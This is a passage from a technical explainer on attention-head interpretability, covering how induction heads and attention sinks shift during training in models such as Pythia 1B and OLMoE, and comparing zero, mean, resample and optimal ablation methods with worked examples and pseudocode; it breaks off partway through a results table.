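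| OLMo 1B | 3 | 10 billion tokens | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 4 | 41 billion tokens | 0.8% | 0.29 |

Most of the final heads are therefore detectable very early, yet the first set of induction heads overlaps the final set by only about a third. Both results can hold because early detection counts only heads in the final set, while the overlap also counts heads that later drop out. For example, if an early test finds six heads, including three of the final four, it has found 75% of the final set, but the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Xu also calculated the overlap from the first checkpoint at which any head passed, which can be earlier than the checkpoint in the third column.

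These sets are so small that adding or removing one head changes the overlap a lot. OLMo 1B began with one induction head and gained two more without losing the first, so its overlap of 0.33 is due entirely to the added heads. In the other two models, strong heads lost the pattern. In OLMoE, the ratios of the two leading heads fell, from 165 to 3 for L7H15 and from 156 to 1 for L6H1, while that of L9H8 rose from 25 to 165. In Pythia 1B, the ratio of L5H7 fell from 164 to about 50.

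The same thing happens with other skills. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. On the task they analysed most closely, different heads filled the roles at different times, but the sequence of steps stayed the same. Successor heads, which raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", help a model complete a range of years with a later year. Their successor behaviour weakened during training, but the models remained good at the task.

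Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed one grammatical skill in more detail. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia 1B got both the singular and the plural version right in 99.0% of sentence pairs, and at the end of training it did so in 94.8%. They tested each head by mean-ablation and by swapping in its output from the other sentence of the pair.

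At step 2,000, two heads in the last layer, L15H7 and L15H2, accounted for almost the whole effect. By step 18,000, a different head, L13H7, mattered most. It remained the most important head until the end of training, when mean-ablating it removed 67% of the model's preference for the right verb. Yao and colleagues also examined ten Pythia 410M models trained from different seeds. None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

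The neurons that supply the heads with information changed less. Yao and colleagues identified a small set of MLP neurons at the subject that accounted for at least half of the effect. Of the 21 neurons in that set at step 18,000, 18 were also in the set identified at the end of training. Their signal went to L15H7 at first and gradually shifted to L13H7.

In one run of Pythia 160M, a skill spread from one head to several. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, used unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one name as the giver of something, so the other person's name should come next. They replaced a head's output with its output from a sentence with a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. From step 20,000 onward, the model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, while the rate of switching for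 the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

He and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of heads that succeeded on more than 90% of prompts, which grew from one head to five. A tiny change in success rate can move a set across the 90% threshold, so the head count exaggerates some of the change. The fall from 93% to 29% does not depend on a threshold.

In the 14-million-parameter model from *Start Making Sense(s)*, disabling head 1 of layer 3 hurt the handling of ambiguous words early in training, and disabling head 2 of the same layer hurt it later. The paper calls this sequence "passing the baton". When "kind of" separated an ambiguous noun from the adjective that settled its meaning, head 1 still attended to the adjective, while head 2 mostly attended to the word just before the noun. The ablation set the heads' query and key matrices to zero instead of their outputs,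 so a disabled head still copied information from tokens but no longer selected them by content.

These studies used different tests, and each found that heads can change while the model's performance holds steady, but none establishes why. The architecture allows this because training can shift contributions between the heads in a layer without changing the sum of their outputs. Yao and colleagues hypothesise that an early, diffuse circuit serves as scaffolding for a smaller, more specialised one.

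### What becomes of a fading head

A head that has lost the induction pattern may still matter for induction. Xu tested this by zeroing the fading heads and measuring accuracy on the synthetic induction task. For comparison, Xu removed four to eight random sets of heads from the same layers. The last column gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the final effect and the average effect of the random removals.

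| Model and heads removed | What they attend to at the end | Change in accuracy when the heads formed | Change at the end | Difference from random removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three fading heads | First token | −10.2 points | +0.3 points | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B, final induction heads | Induction target | not given | −3.8 points | −2.9 |
| OLMoE, L10H2 (fading) | First token | not given | −0.3 points | −1.1 |
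| OLMoE, L6H1 (fading) | Earlier copy of the current token | not given | −3.1 points | −5.5 |
| OLMoE, L3H15 (never an induction head) | Earlier copy of the current token | not given | −3.2 points | −5.6 |

The fading heads that became attention sinks had stopped contributing. Ablating Pythia's three such heads together lowered its score by about ten points early in training but had no effect at the end. L6H1 instead became a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to the previous occurrence of the same token. Induction still depended on L6H1, even though its induction ratio had fallen from 156 to 1.

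Both kinds of head occur within OLMoE, so the difference does not come from comparing architectures. But final accuracy was only 4% to 5%, so a loss of three points is most of what the model had. A single random removal can also shift accuracy by several points, which is why Xu used a range of controls. L6H1 and L7H15 are the only clear cases of induction heads turning into duplicate-token heads, and both come from one training run.

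Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier copy of the current token is itself a step in induction. The standard circuit does not obviously need a duplicate-token head for this, because the induction head finds its target using information written by a previous-token head. The ablations show that OLMoE depends on its duplicate-token heads, but not how later heads use their output. An experimenter who selects heads by a threshold on the induction pattern can therefore miss heads that the skill requires.

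### How attention sinks form

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first token as a place where heads put attention weight that has no useful target. Many heads that use it this way contribute little to particular tasks, but removing the first token can seriously damage a model trained to rely on it.

The share of heads that are sink heads grew differently in Xu's three models. In Pythia 1B it rose gradually, from 11% at 6 billion tokens to 46% at 80 billion and 58% at the end. In OLMo 1B it jumped from 7% to 70% between two consecutive checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. OLMoE trained on the same kind of data as OLMo 1B, but its share rose gradually, reaching 42% at 104 billion tokens and 76% at the end. The type of data alone therefore does not determine whether the rise is gradual or sudden.

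None of the models had a sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint. Sinks first appeared nearer the middle of the network, and they appeared late or never in the layers just above the second.

Xu concludes that induction heads and attention sinks form in separate transitions. OLMo 1B had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but it took until 264 billion for half of its heads to become sinks. For OLMoE, the figures are 20 billion and 419 billion. The gap looks larger than it would if Xu had compared when each type first appeared, because the figures compare when a few induction heads had formed with when half of all heads had become sinks. OLMoE already had some sinks at 20 billion tokens, its earliest published checkpoint. Still, sinks clearly keep spreading long after the number of induction heads has settled.

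By a stricter threshold, the number of sink heads grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and, unlike with induction heads, no head in any of the three models stopped being a sink. This may be due to saturation, since a head with nearly all its attention weight on the first token gets almost no gradient on its other scores.

The spread of sinks complicates comparisons between checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) replaced attention weights one head at a time with the same head's weights from a later checkpoint, after a skill had appeared. Many of the heads whose replacement most changed the probability of the correct token behaved like sinks. Excluding heads that already attended most to the first token did not solve the problem, because others were still becoming sinks. The study therefore excluded every head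 in which attention from every position to the first token rose between the two checkpoints.

### Watching heads diverge without removing them

Some measures change before a head's attention pattern is recognisable. Xu tracked the effective number of directions in each head's output, the measure that *Spectral Probe-Circuits* used to find heads in its six models. For L4H4, Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. The head's induction ratio was still 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and first exceeded 50 at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. All ten final induction heads in the three models showed this early rise. However, a rise does not indicate which skill is forming, and it also occurs in heads that later lose the pattern.

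Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured heads by how precisely training has to set their weights. Take all the settings of one head's weights, close to the trained ones, that change the loss by less than a small amount $t$, and let $V(t)$ be the volume they occupy. The refined local learning coefficient is the number of times this volume halves when $t$ is halved, in the limit of very small $t$:

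$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

Suppose a head had a single weight, and moving it by $w$ raised the loss by $w^2$. The allowed range would be $2\sqrt{t}$ wide, so halving $t$ would shrink it by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the coefficient would be 1/2. If the loss rose by $w^4$, the coefficient would be 1/4, and if the weight had no effect, it would be 0. A higher coefficient means the head's weights hold more information about the task.

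The coefficient is called "refined" because researchers can measure it for one head, with the rest of the model held fixed, or for one kind of data. They estimate it by repeatedly making small random changes to the head's weights, keeping them near their trained values, and averaging the rise in loss.

Wang and colleagues calculated each head's refined local learning coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The heads' curves started out similar and then separated. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves by shape into groups that matched the types the researchers had assigned by other means: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that memorise common sequences of tokens. The memorising heads had the highest coefficients, and heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, had lower ones.

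Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Ablation supported this difference, since removing that head harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters the most.

Some heads in the small model also changed function during training. At step 8,500, several heads that later became previous-token or induction heads were helping to predict common sequences. One first-layer head was initially important for one set of sequences and later for matching brackets, and a second-layer head came to depend on the first layer for nested brackets.

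The theory behind these estimates assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of heads more than the exact values. Even a correct ranking would show only that heads differ in complexity, so identifying the head that carries a skill still requires ablation.

### Which checkpoint a result applies to

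Researchers often pick out a head in the finished model and trace it back through earlier checkpoints. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did this for one head in Pythia 160M, recording how much attention it put on a second mention in the text. That attention weight was 0.009 at step 2,000, 0.849 at step 3,000, 0.692 at step 5,000 and 0.934 at the end of training. This method closely dates the change in that head, but it cannot reveal other heads that carried the skill earlier and then lost it. Xu found such heads only by testing every head at each checkpoint.

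Comparing models of different sizes cannot replace comparing checkpoints. Tran's *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* studies heads that join the words of technical terms such as "screen reader". Removing these heads lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in a model with 160 million parameters but raised it by 33.3 points in one with 2.8 billion. Tran describes the heads in the larger model as "functionally superseded".

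But the larger model was trained separately from the smaller one, so the result shows that heads of the same kind can help one model and hurt another, not that any head changed from helpful to harmful. Tran's evidence about change during training is correlational. The strength of the binding pattern correlated with better performance early in training (0.57) and with slightly worse performance later (−0.20).

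An ablation identifies the head that carries a skill at one checkpoint, so a report of the result should state which checkpoint was tested. An early checkpoint can supply a shortlist, since most of the final induction heads are already detectable, but some heads on the list will fade and others will join. The test should be repeated after further training or fine-tuning, and Tigges and colleagues point out that most deployed models undergo one or the other. A negative result at the end of training doesn't show that a head never carried the skill. Removing the three fading heads in Pythia 1B lowered performance by ten points earlier in training, but a test of only the finished model would have missed their role.

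## Why test for a skill by setting a head's output to zero?

A layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so zeroing one head removes its contribution while leaving the model's weights and the input text unchanged. Any change in the test score must therefore come from the removal, and its size measures how much the model relied on the head, directly or through later layers. Huang counts the change as evidence about the head only if it exceeds the effect of removing comparable heads on fresh examples.

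### What attention weights leave out

Researchers used to read attention weights as explanations of what a model had done. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how that practice lost support. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction, so a model's prediction may not depend on the pattern it shows. Serrano and Smith found in the same year that removing heavily attended tokens often made little difference, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes caused severe failures.

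One reason to set a head's output to zero, rather than only inspect its attention weights, is that the output also depends on the value vectors. A head with a weight of 0.9 on some token writes almost nothing if the value vector there is close to zero, and a weight of 0.1 can contribute a lot if the value vector is large. Ablation removes the combined effect of the weights and values.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) estimated the importance of each head in translation models by tracing predictions back through the network, and compared it with how sharply the head focused on single tokens. The two measures mostly agreed. The exception was the most important head in the first layer, whose attention was spread out. This head favoured the rarest words in a sentence.

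### Origins in pruning

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads to learn whether transformers need them all, not to look for skills. A model with fewer heads runs faster. Their main test case was a model that translated English into French and had 96 heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They zeroed these heads one at a time and measured BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those improved it. At the 1% significance threshold they used, chance alone would produce about one significant change.

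Michel and colleagues could prune about 20% of the heads in the translation model at once, and 40% in a version of BERT, without a noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply when they pruned more. Removing all but the best head in one layer that links the two halves of the translation model lowered its score by more than 13 BLEU points.

They also pruned a smaller translation model at different points in its training. In the first two epochs (passes through the data), performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of which heads they removed first. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the BLEU score. So the heads were about equally important at first and became unequal during training, which fits the theory of specialisation.

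Voita and colleagues determined which heads to prune during training by multiplying each encoder head's output by a learned gate and penalising the number of open gates. On one English–Russian dataset, pruning 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU, and on a simpler dataset of film subtitles, pruning all but four lowered it by 0.25. Heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object, tended to be pruned last.

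These figures do not show that the finished model relied on so few heads. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the others had done. Zero-ablation, by contrast, leaves all the weights fixed. Both pruning studies also scored translation as a whole, so removing a head that matters only for, say, copying names would barely change the score.

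### The constant part and the varying part

Zero is not the only value an experimenter can put in a head's place, and the choice affects what the test measures. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, separate a head's output at a given position into its average over many texts and its deviation from that average on the text $x$:

$$r^h(x) = \mu^h + \delta^h(x)$$

Zero-ablation removes both parts. Mean-ablation replaces the output with $\mu^h$ and so removes only $\delta^h(x)$, the part that depends on the text.

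The difference is largest for a head whose output is nearly constant. In an invented example, a model answers yes-or-no questions, and half of the correct answers are "yes". Along one direction of the residual stream, earlier layers write $+1$ when the answer is yes and $-1$ when it is no. One head adds 100.1 in the same direction on half of the texts and 99.9 on the rest, regardless of the answer. Training has adjusted a later neuron to this offset, so the model answers "yes" whenever the total exceeds 100.

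| Head's output | Total when the answer is yes | Total when the answer is no | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100.9 or 101.1 | 98.9 or 99.1 | 100% |
| Replaced by its mean, 100 | 101 | 99 | 100% |
| Replaced by zero | 1 | −1 | 50% |

With the head zeroed, the total never exceeds 100, so the model always answers "no". The model depends on the constant 100 that the head adds, but that constant carries no information about the answer, and any other source of it would work as well.

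The definition of a carrier does not always exclude a head that only supplies a constant. If other skills need the same constant, zeroing the head's output hurts them too, and comparing the skills reveals the problem. If only the yes-or-no neuron uses the constant, the head meets the definition even though it contributes no computation to the skill.

Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, found heads of roughly this kind in a three-layer model that continued number sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant. When they replaced the outputs of all eight middle-layer heads with their averages over 1,000 sequences, the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that the outputs hardly depended on the input and acted as a fixed offset. Mean-ablation leaves that offset in place,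 so it cannot show how much the model needs it.

The average also depends on the texts used to compute it. Suppose a head writes one vector when a passage repeats itself and another when it doesn't. If all the reference texts are repetitive, the average preserves the repetition signal, and mean-ablation makes the head look less important than it would with ordinary reference text. Prompts of different lengths can also cause a problem. If only one prompt in the set reaches the 20th token, the average at that position is that prompt's own output, so replacing the output with the average changes nothing there.

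### Resampling and optimal ablation

A head's average output may be a value that the head never produces. For example, a head that always writes either $+1$ or $-1$ may have an average of 0. Resample-ablation avoids this by inserting the head's output from another text, drawn at random from the same dataset. The inserted value is realistic, but it reflects the other text instead of the one being tested.

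*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a head's output can harm a model's performance. The replacement can delete information that the model needed, or it can cause spoofing, which means inserting information that misleads later layers because it fits a different input or conflicts with the rest of the residual stream. An experimenter who wants to know what a head contributes is trying to measure the effect of deletion, but the drop in the score combines both effects.

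Resampling a head's output can raise the loss much more than removing its information would, as a variant of their example shows. Suppose a model relies on one head to tell two equally common inputs apart, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. If the head's information disappeared and the model gave each answer a probability of 0.5, the loss would be $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69 nats. With resampling, half of the replacements come from the other input, so the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of 4.61 nats. The average loss over all replacements is 2.31 nats, more than three times the loss from removing the information.

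Optimal ablation, the method Li and Janson propose, uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, r^h \to a),\; M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x;\, r^h \to a)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two predictions. Li and Janson start with $a$ at the average and improve it by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights.

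Of all replacements that ignore the input, the best constant does the least damage. A random choice among constants does their average damage, which is at least that of the best one. The mean is the best constant when later layers respond linearly and damage is measured by squared error, but transformers are not linear. Suppose later layers use only the size of the $\pm 1$ written by the head described above, and not its sign. Replacing that output with its mean of 0 disrupts them, while replacing it with 1 changes nothing.

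Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% of the damage done by zeroing, 17.7% of that done by resampling and 33.0% of that done by mean ablation. Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, so the empirical result is the size of the gap. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, which would mean that most of the damage from zeroing on this task did not come from lost information.

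The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. An experimenter's choice of the top few heads could therefore depend on the replacement used.

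Each method answers a different question about a head.

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | How well does the model do with the head switched off entirely? |
| Average output | How well does it do without the part of the output that varies with the text? |
| Output from a random text | How well does it do when the head's output belongs to a different text? |
| Output from a matched text | How much does one chosen difference between texts affect the answer through this head? |
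| Best constant | How well could the rest of the model do with no information from this head about the text? |

Counterfactual ablation is the most specific, but it requires matched pairs of texts, which are hard to construct for open-ended skills. Optimal ablation works for any task, but it requires a separate search for the best constant for each head. It can also understate how much a head matters. If most of the answers in a test set are "yes", the best constant may push the model toward "yes" and hide some of the drop in performance.

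### Is zero a state the model has ever met?

The main objection to zero-ablation is that the later layers may never have received a residual stream with one head's output missing, because standard training does not switch heads off. There is then no particular reason to expect them to behave sensibly. In the yes-or-no example, the neuron had only received totals near 100. A collapse may therefore result more from the unfamiliar input than from the loss of the head's contribution.

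Training with dropout on whole heads would expose the model to head outputs of zero before the test. Li and Janson point out that this would also change the model under study. Training a model to work with missing heads favors storing the same ability in several of them, which makes the ability harder to locate.

The objection also applies to the alternatives. Li and Janson note that the values of a model's components almost determine one another, so nearly any replacement produces a combination that never occurred in training. They argue that this is harmless in itself, as long as later layers process the replacement as they would the original. Zero may be more likely to disrupt that processing than a value near the head's usual output.

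*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compares replacements for the output of five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that a separate search had linked to mathematics, showing how much the choice of replacement matters in this case. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K (a set of school-level word problems), plain arithmetic and an average of four general benchmarks.

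| Replacement | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Mean | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |

Mean-ablation keeps the constant part of each head's output, yet it did about nine-tenths as much damage as zeroing, so most of the loss from zeroing cannot come from removing that constant. The difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 4 to 9 points. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6.0 points on average, so the damage depends on which heads are zeroed. However, the two methods were shown to agree for only one set of heads in one model.

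Li and Subramani (2026) made the same check in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They zeroed sets of heads and MLPs in five models on six tasks, then repeated the experiments with average outputs and reached the same conclusions. But the two methods can disagree. Fittschen and colleagues saw an induction circuit fail when they zeroed an MLP and largely recover when they used the MLP's average output instead.

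Park and colleagues defend zeroing on different grounds. They ask how benchmark scores change when a group of heads is switched off completely in models trained to reason through mathematics problems at length. Zero is the right value for that question, even if the later layers have never received it before. They also argue that a representative average output is hard to obtain because the texts differ so much in length, content and stage of reasoning. They treat a large drop as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, not as an exact estimate of what the heads do.

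Park and colleagues support the choice with a pilot experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Mean-ablating five heads linked to reasoning lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads linked to the original model. They took this as a sign that mean-ablation distinguished poorly between the two groups. It could equally mean that the groups contribute about the same amount of text-dependent information to this test, so a method that separates them more clearly is not necessarily more accurate.

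In one of their zero-ablation tests, zeroing a group of heads linked to a general-knowledge quiz lowered the same model's scores on all four reasoning benchmarks to 0, from between 18.6 and 66.2. In the seven-billion-parameter version, zeroing the quiz heads lowered two scores slightly and raised the other two. The first model's scores of 0 look more like a general breakdown than the loss of one skill. Mean-ablating the same heads would help show whether a missing constant caused the breakdown.

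### Heads that rest on an attention sink

Zero may be close to a normal output for a head that often attends mostly to an attention sink such as the first token. If that token's value vector is small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream when it attends there, so later layers have often operated with almost no contribution from it.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the fact that a head's result is a weighted average of value vectors. The length of an average cannot exceed the average of the lengths. If the first token has a weight of $1 - \varepsilon$ and no other value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

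$$\|r_i\| \le (1-\varepsilon)\,\|v_1\| + \varepsilon\, V_{\max}$$

If a head puts an attention weight of 0.95 on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other value vectors have length 10 at most, the head's output has a length of at most about 0.6. The same head could write a vector of length 10 when it attends to other tokens. *One Token Is Enough* calls the first case an approximate "no-op", a step that leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged.

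*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head putting all its weight on one token can output exactly zero only if that token's value vector is zero. The study also trained models on a task in which a head had to output zero for flagged tokens and reproduce the others. The models learned to direct attention from the flagged tokens to one shared token, whose value vector shrank toward zero.

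Measurements on larger models fit this account. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites several studies that found much smaller value vectors for sink tokens than for other tokens, in models including BERT, Llama and OLMo. The ablations of Pythia 1B also fit, since zeroing the three former induction heads that had become sink heads made no difference to induction.

This answers the objection only in part. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads that attend mainly to the first token for most of a text and become active at particular trigger tokens. Later layers are adapted to near-zero output from such a head while it is dormant. But a test of the head's skill removes its output at a trigger token, where the rest of the residual stream indicates that the head should be active, and later layers are not adapted to that combination.

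A head can also attend mostly to the first token and still strongly affect the model's performance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found that head L0H31 in Llama 3.1 8B puts the vast majority of its attention on that token, yet zeroing the head's output lowered accuracy by 47.0 points on programming tasks and 13.2 points on general benchmarks. The paper suggests that the head may help later attention sinks form.

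A simpler possibility is that L0H31 may be writing a constant. If every text begins with the same start marker, the first token's value vector is always the same, so a head that attends almost entirely to that token writes nearly the same output every time. If the value vector is not small, the head resembles the one that always adds 100. Mean-ablating L0H31 would test this. If the scores recovered, that would suggest the model depends on the head's constant output and not on information the head takes from the text.

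## How is a zero-ablation test run and checked?

The result of a zero-ablation test depends on where in the code the experimenter applies the zero, which score they record, how they choose the heads, and what they compare those heads with. Huang checked these choices in turn on GPT-2 small, using the four-word copying task, and each check changed the conclusion.

### The procedure

1. Fix the skill's test set. Huang used 200 copying items, in which the model has to supply the last of four repeated words.
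2. Fix an off-target set that tests something else. Huang used 200 additions of numbers from 1 to 20.
3. Split the skill's examples into a discovery half, for choosing heads, and a held-out half, for testing them. Do this before measuring any head.
4. Record the intact model's score on every set.
5. Zero each head in turn and record how far the score falls on every set.
6. Rank the heads by their drop on the discovery half and keep the top few. Huang kept five.
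7. Look up the drops for those heads on the held-out half.
8. Compare them with the drops for random heads and for other heads in the same layers.
9. Compare them with the drops on the off-target set.

In pseudocode:

```
sets = discovery, heldout, offtarget

for d in sets:
    base[d] = mean log-probability of the right answers in d

for head in all_heads:                      # 144 in GPT-2 small
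    for d in sets:
        zero this head's slice of the output projection's input
        drop[head, d] = base[d] - mean log-probability in d
        restore the head

top         = the 5 heads with the largest drop on discovery
effect      = average drop of top on heldout
specificity = effect - average drop of top on offtarget

repeat 1000 times:
    draw 5 control heads
    count the draw if its average drop on heldout >= effect
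```

Kadem and Zheng point out that testing every head individually takes one evaluation per head, so the number of evaluations is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. For GPT-2 small, that is 144 evaluations, plus one for the intact model. Three sets of examples therefore require 435 forward passes, if each pass handles a whole set as one batch. Huang's full pipeline, including an extra comparison described below, took 199 seconds on a desktop processor without a graphics card. The 1,000 control draws needed no further passes because they reused the 144 recorded drops.

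The search takes more work in larger models, which tend to have more heads to test and need more compute for each pass. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search in five recent Qwen and Gemma models, which had between 128 and 1,152 candidate heads.

### Where to put the zero

Machine-learning libraries let an experimenter attach a hook, a small function that runs at a chosen point in the model and can change the numbers there. The hook has to act on the input to the output projection, because the projection mixes the heads. In GPT-2 small, that input has 768 numbers, 64 from each head.

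It is easy to attach the hook to the output of the whole attention block instead. That output also has 768 numbers, so the code can zero 64 of them without an error.

A layer with two heads shows the difference. Each head's result is a single number, 2 for head 1 and 1 for head 2, and the residual stream has two channels:

$$W_O\, r = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 5 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix}$$

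The first column of the matrix is head 1's slice of the output projection, and the second column is head 2's.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 contributes | 2 | 4 |
| Head 2 contributes | 3 | −1 |
| Intact output | 5 | 3 |
| Output with head 1 zeroed before the projection | 3 | −1 |
| Output with channel 1 zeroed after the projection | 0 | 3 |

Zeroing head 1's output before the projection leaves exactly head 2's contribution. Zeroing channel 1 after the projection instead removes 2 from head 1's contribution and 3 from head 2's, and leaves head 1's largest contribution, the 4 in channel 2.

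Huang found the misplaced hook in existing code and ran it beside the correct one. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of drops had a correlation of only 0.057, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relationship. The two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, gave a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap. The wrong hook produces a complete and plausible-looking ranking, so the mistake is not visible in the output.

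A short test before the experiment can catch errors in the ablation hook. Huang's code checks that the hook zeroes the requested head's slice of the projection input and leaves the rest of that input unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

In GPT-2 small, the width of the slice equals the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads, but this doesn't hold for every model. Kadir and colleagues therefore take the slice's width from the model's settings.

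Experimenters zero the head at every position in the text, not only at the last one, where the model gives its answer, because a later layer can read what the head writes at an earlier position. In the induction example A B C A, the previous-token head records at position 2 that the preceding token was A. An experimenter who zeroed the head only at position 4 would leave the circuit intact and might conclude that the head was unimportant.

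### Which score to record

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying items right and none of the additions. Huang argues that accuracy is a poor measure in both cases. Accuracy cannot fall further at 0%, and although it can fall a lot from near 100%, it stays the same if the model becomes less confident but still ranks the right answer first.

Log-probability shows these smaller changes. The intact model's average on the copying items was −0.83 nats, or a typical probability of about 0.44 for the right word. A drop of 0.412 nats, the average for the five selected heads, would lower that to about 0.29. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a word with a probability of 0.29 is often still the most likely one, so accuracy could stay the same.

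Log-probability has its own weakness. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and each successive removal reduces the right answer's logit lead over the wrong answer by 2.

| Lead in logits | Probability of the right answer | Log-probability | Fall in log-probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | – | Yes |
| 3 | 0.953 | −0.049 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.313 | 0.26 | Yes |
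| −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 | 1.00 | No |
| −3 | 0.047 | −3.049 | 1.74 | No |

Accuracy changes in only one of the four removals. Log-probability changes in all four, but the change in the first, where the model is very confident, is about 40 times smaller than in the last. The lead, usually called the logit difference, falls by the same amount each time.

For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that alter a model's internal values, recommends continuous measures that are linear in the logits for exploratory work, where the aim is to give each component partial credit. It says accuracy suits confirmation, since experimenters often care about whether the model gets the question right. But the logit difference requires a specific wrong answer for comparison, and it can miss damage that makes a third answer the most likely. Log-probability doesn't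 require a wrong answer for comparison. Compression was a minor problem in Huang's copying task because the model was far from certain.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) prefers the raw logit of the right answer. In one test on Pythia 1B, removing a set of heads changed that logit by 52.5 standard deviations but the loss by only 1.95. In OLMo, accuracy fell from 1.00% to 0.25%, a fourfold drop but only 0.75 percentage points. The paper recommends reporting the logit, accuracy and loss together, after checking that all three moved in the expected direction. The check is useful because a raw logit can mislead too. If a removal lowers every token's logit equally, the right answer's logit falls but its probability doesn't change.

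### Why the largest of 144 effects needs fresh examples

Every measured drop contains some error because the test set is a limited sample. An experimenter who picks the heads with the largest drops tends to pick ones with large positive errors, so those drops overstate the true effects.

Suppose no head mattered and each measured drop were independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five largest of 144 drops would still average about 0.11 nats, but the same five heads would average about zero on fresh examples.

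Comparing the selected heads with random ones is informative only on examples that played no part in the selection. On the discovery examples, the selected five have the largest average drop of any five heads by construction. There are about 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144, so a thousand random draws would almost certainly all have smaller average drops, even if every drop were noise.

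In Huang's experiment, the selection did little harm. All 144 heads ranked in almost the same order on the held-out half as on the discovery half, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The experimenter can learn this only by measuring both halves. Huang used a single split and did not check whether a different one would have selected the same five heads.

### Comparing with matched heads

Whether a drop of 0.412 nats is large depends on how much removing other heads affects GPT-2 small, so Huang compared the five selected heads with two kinds of control. Each random draw took five of the 144 heads. Each layer-matched draw took five unselected heads from the same layers as the selection, three from layer 0 and one each from layers 1 and 11.

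| Heads | Average drop on held-out copying items | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 nats | 0.353 to 0.474 |
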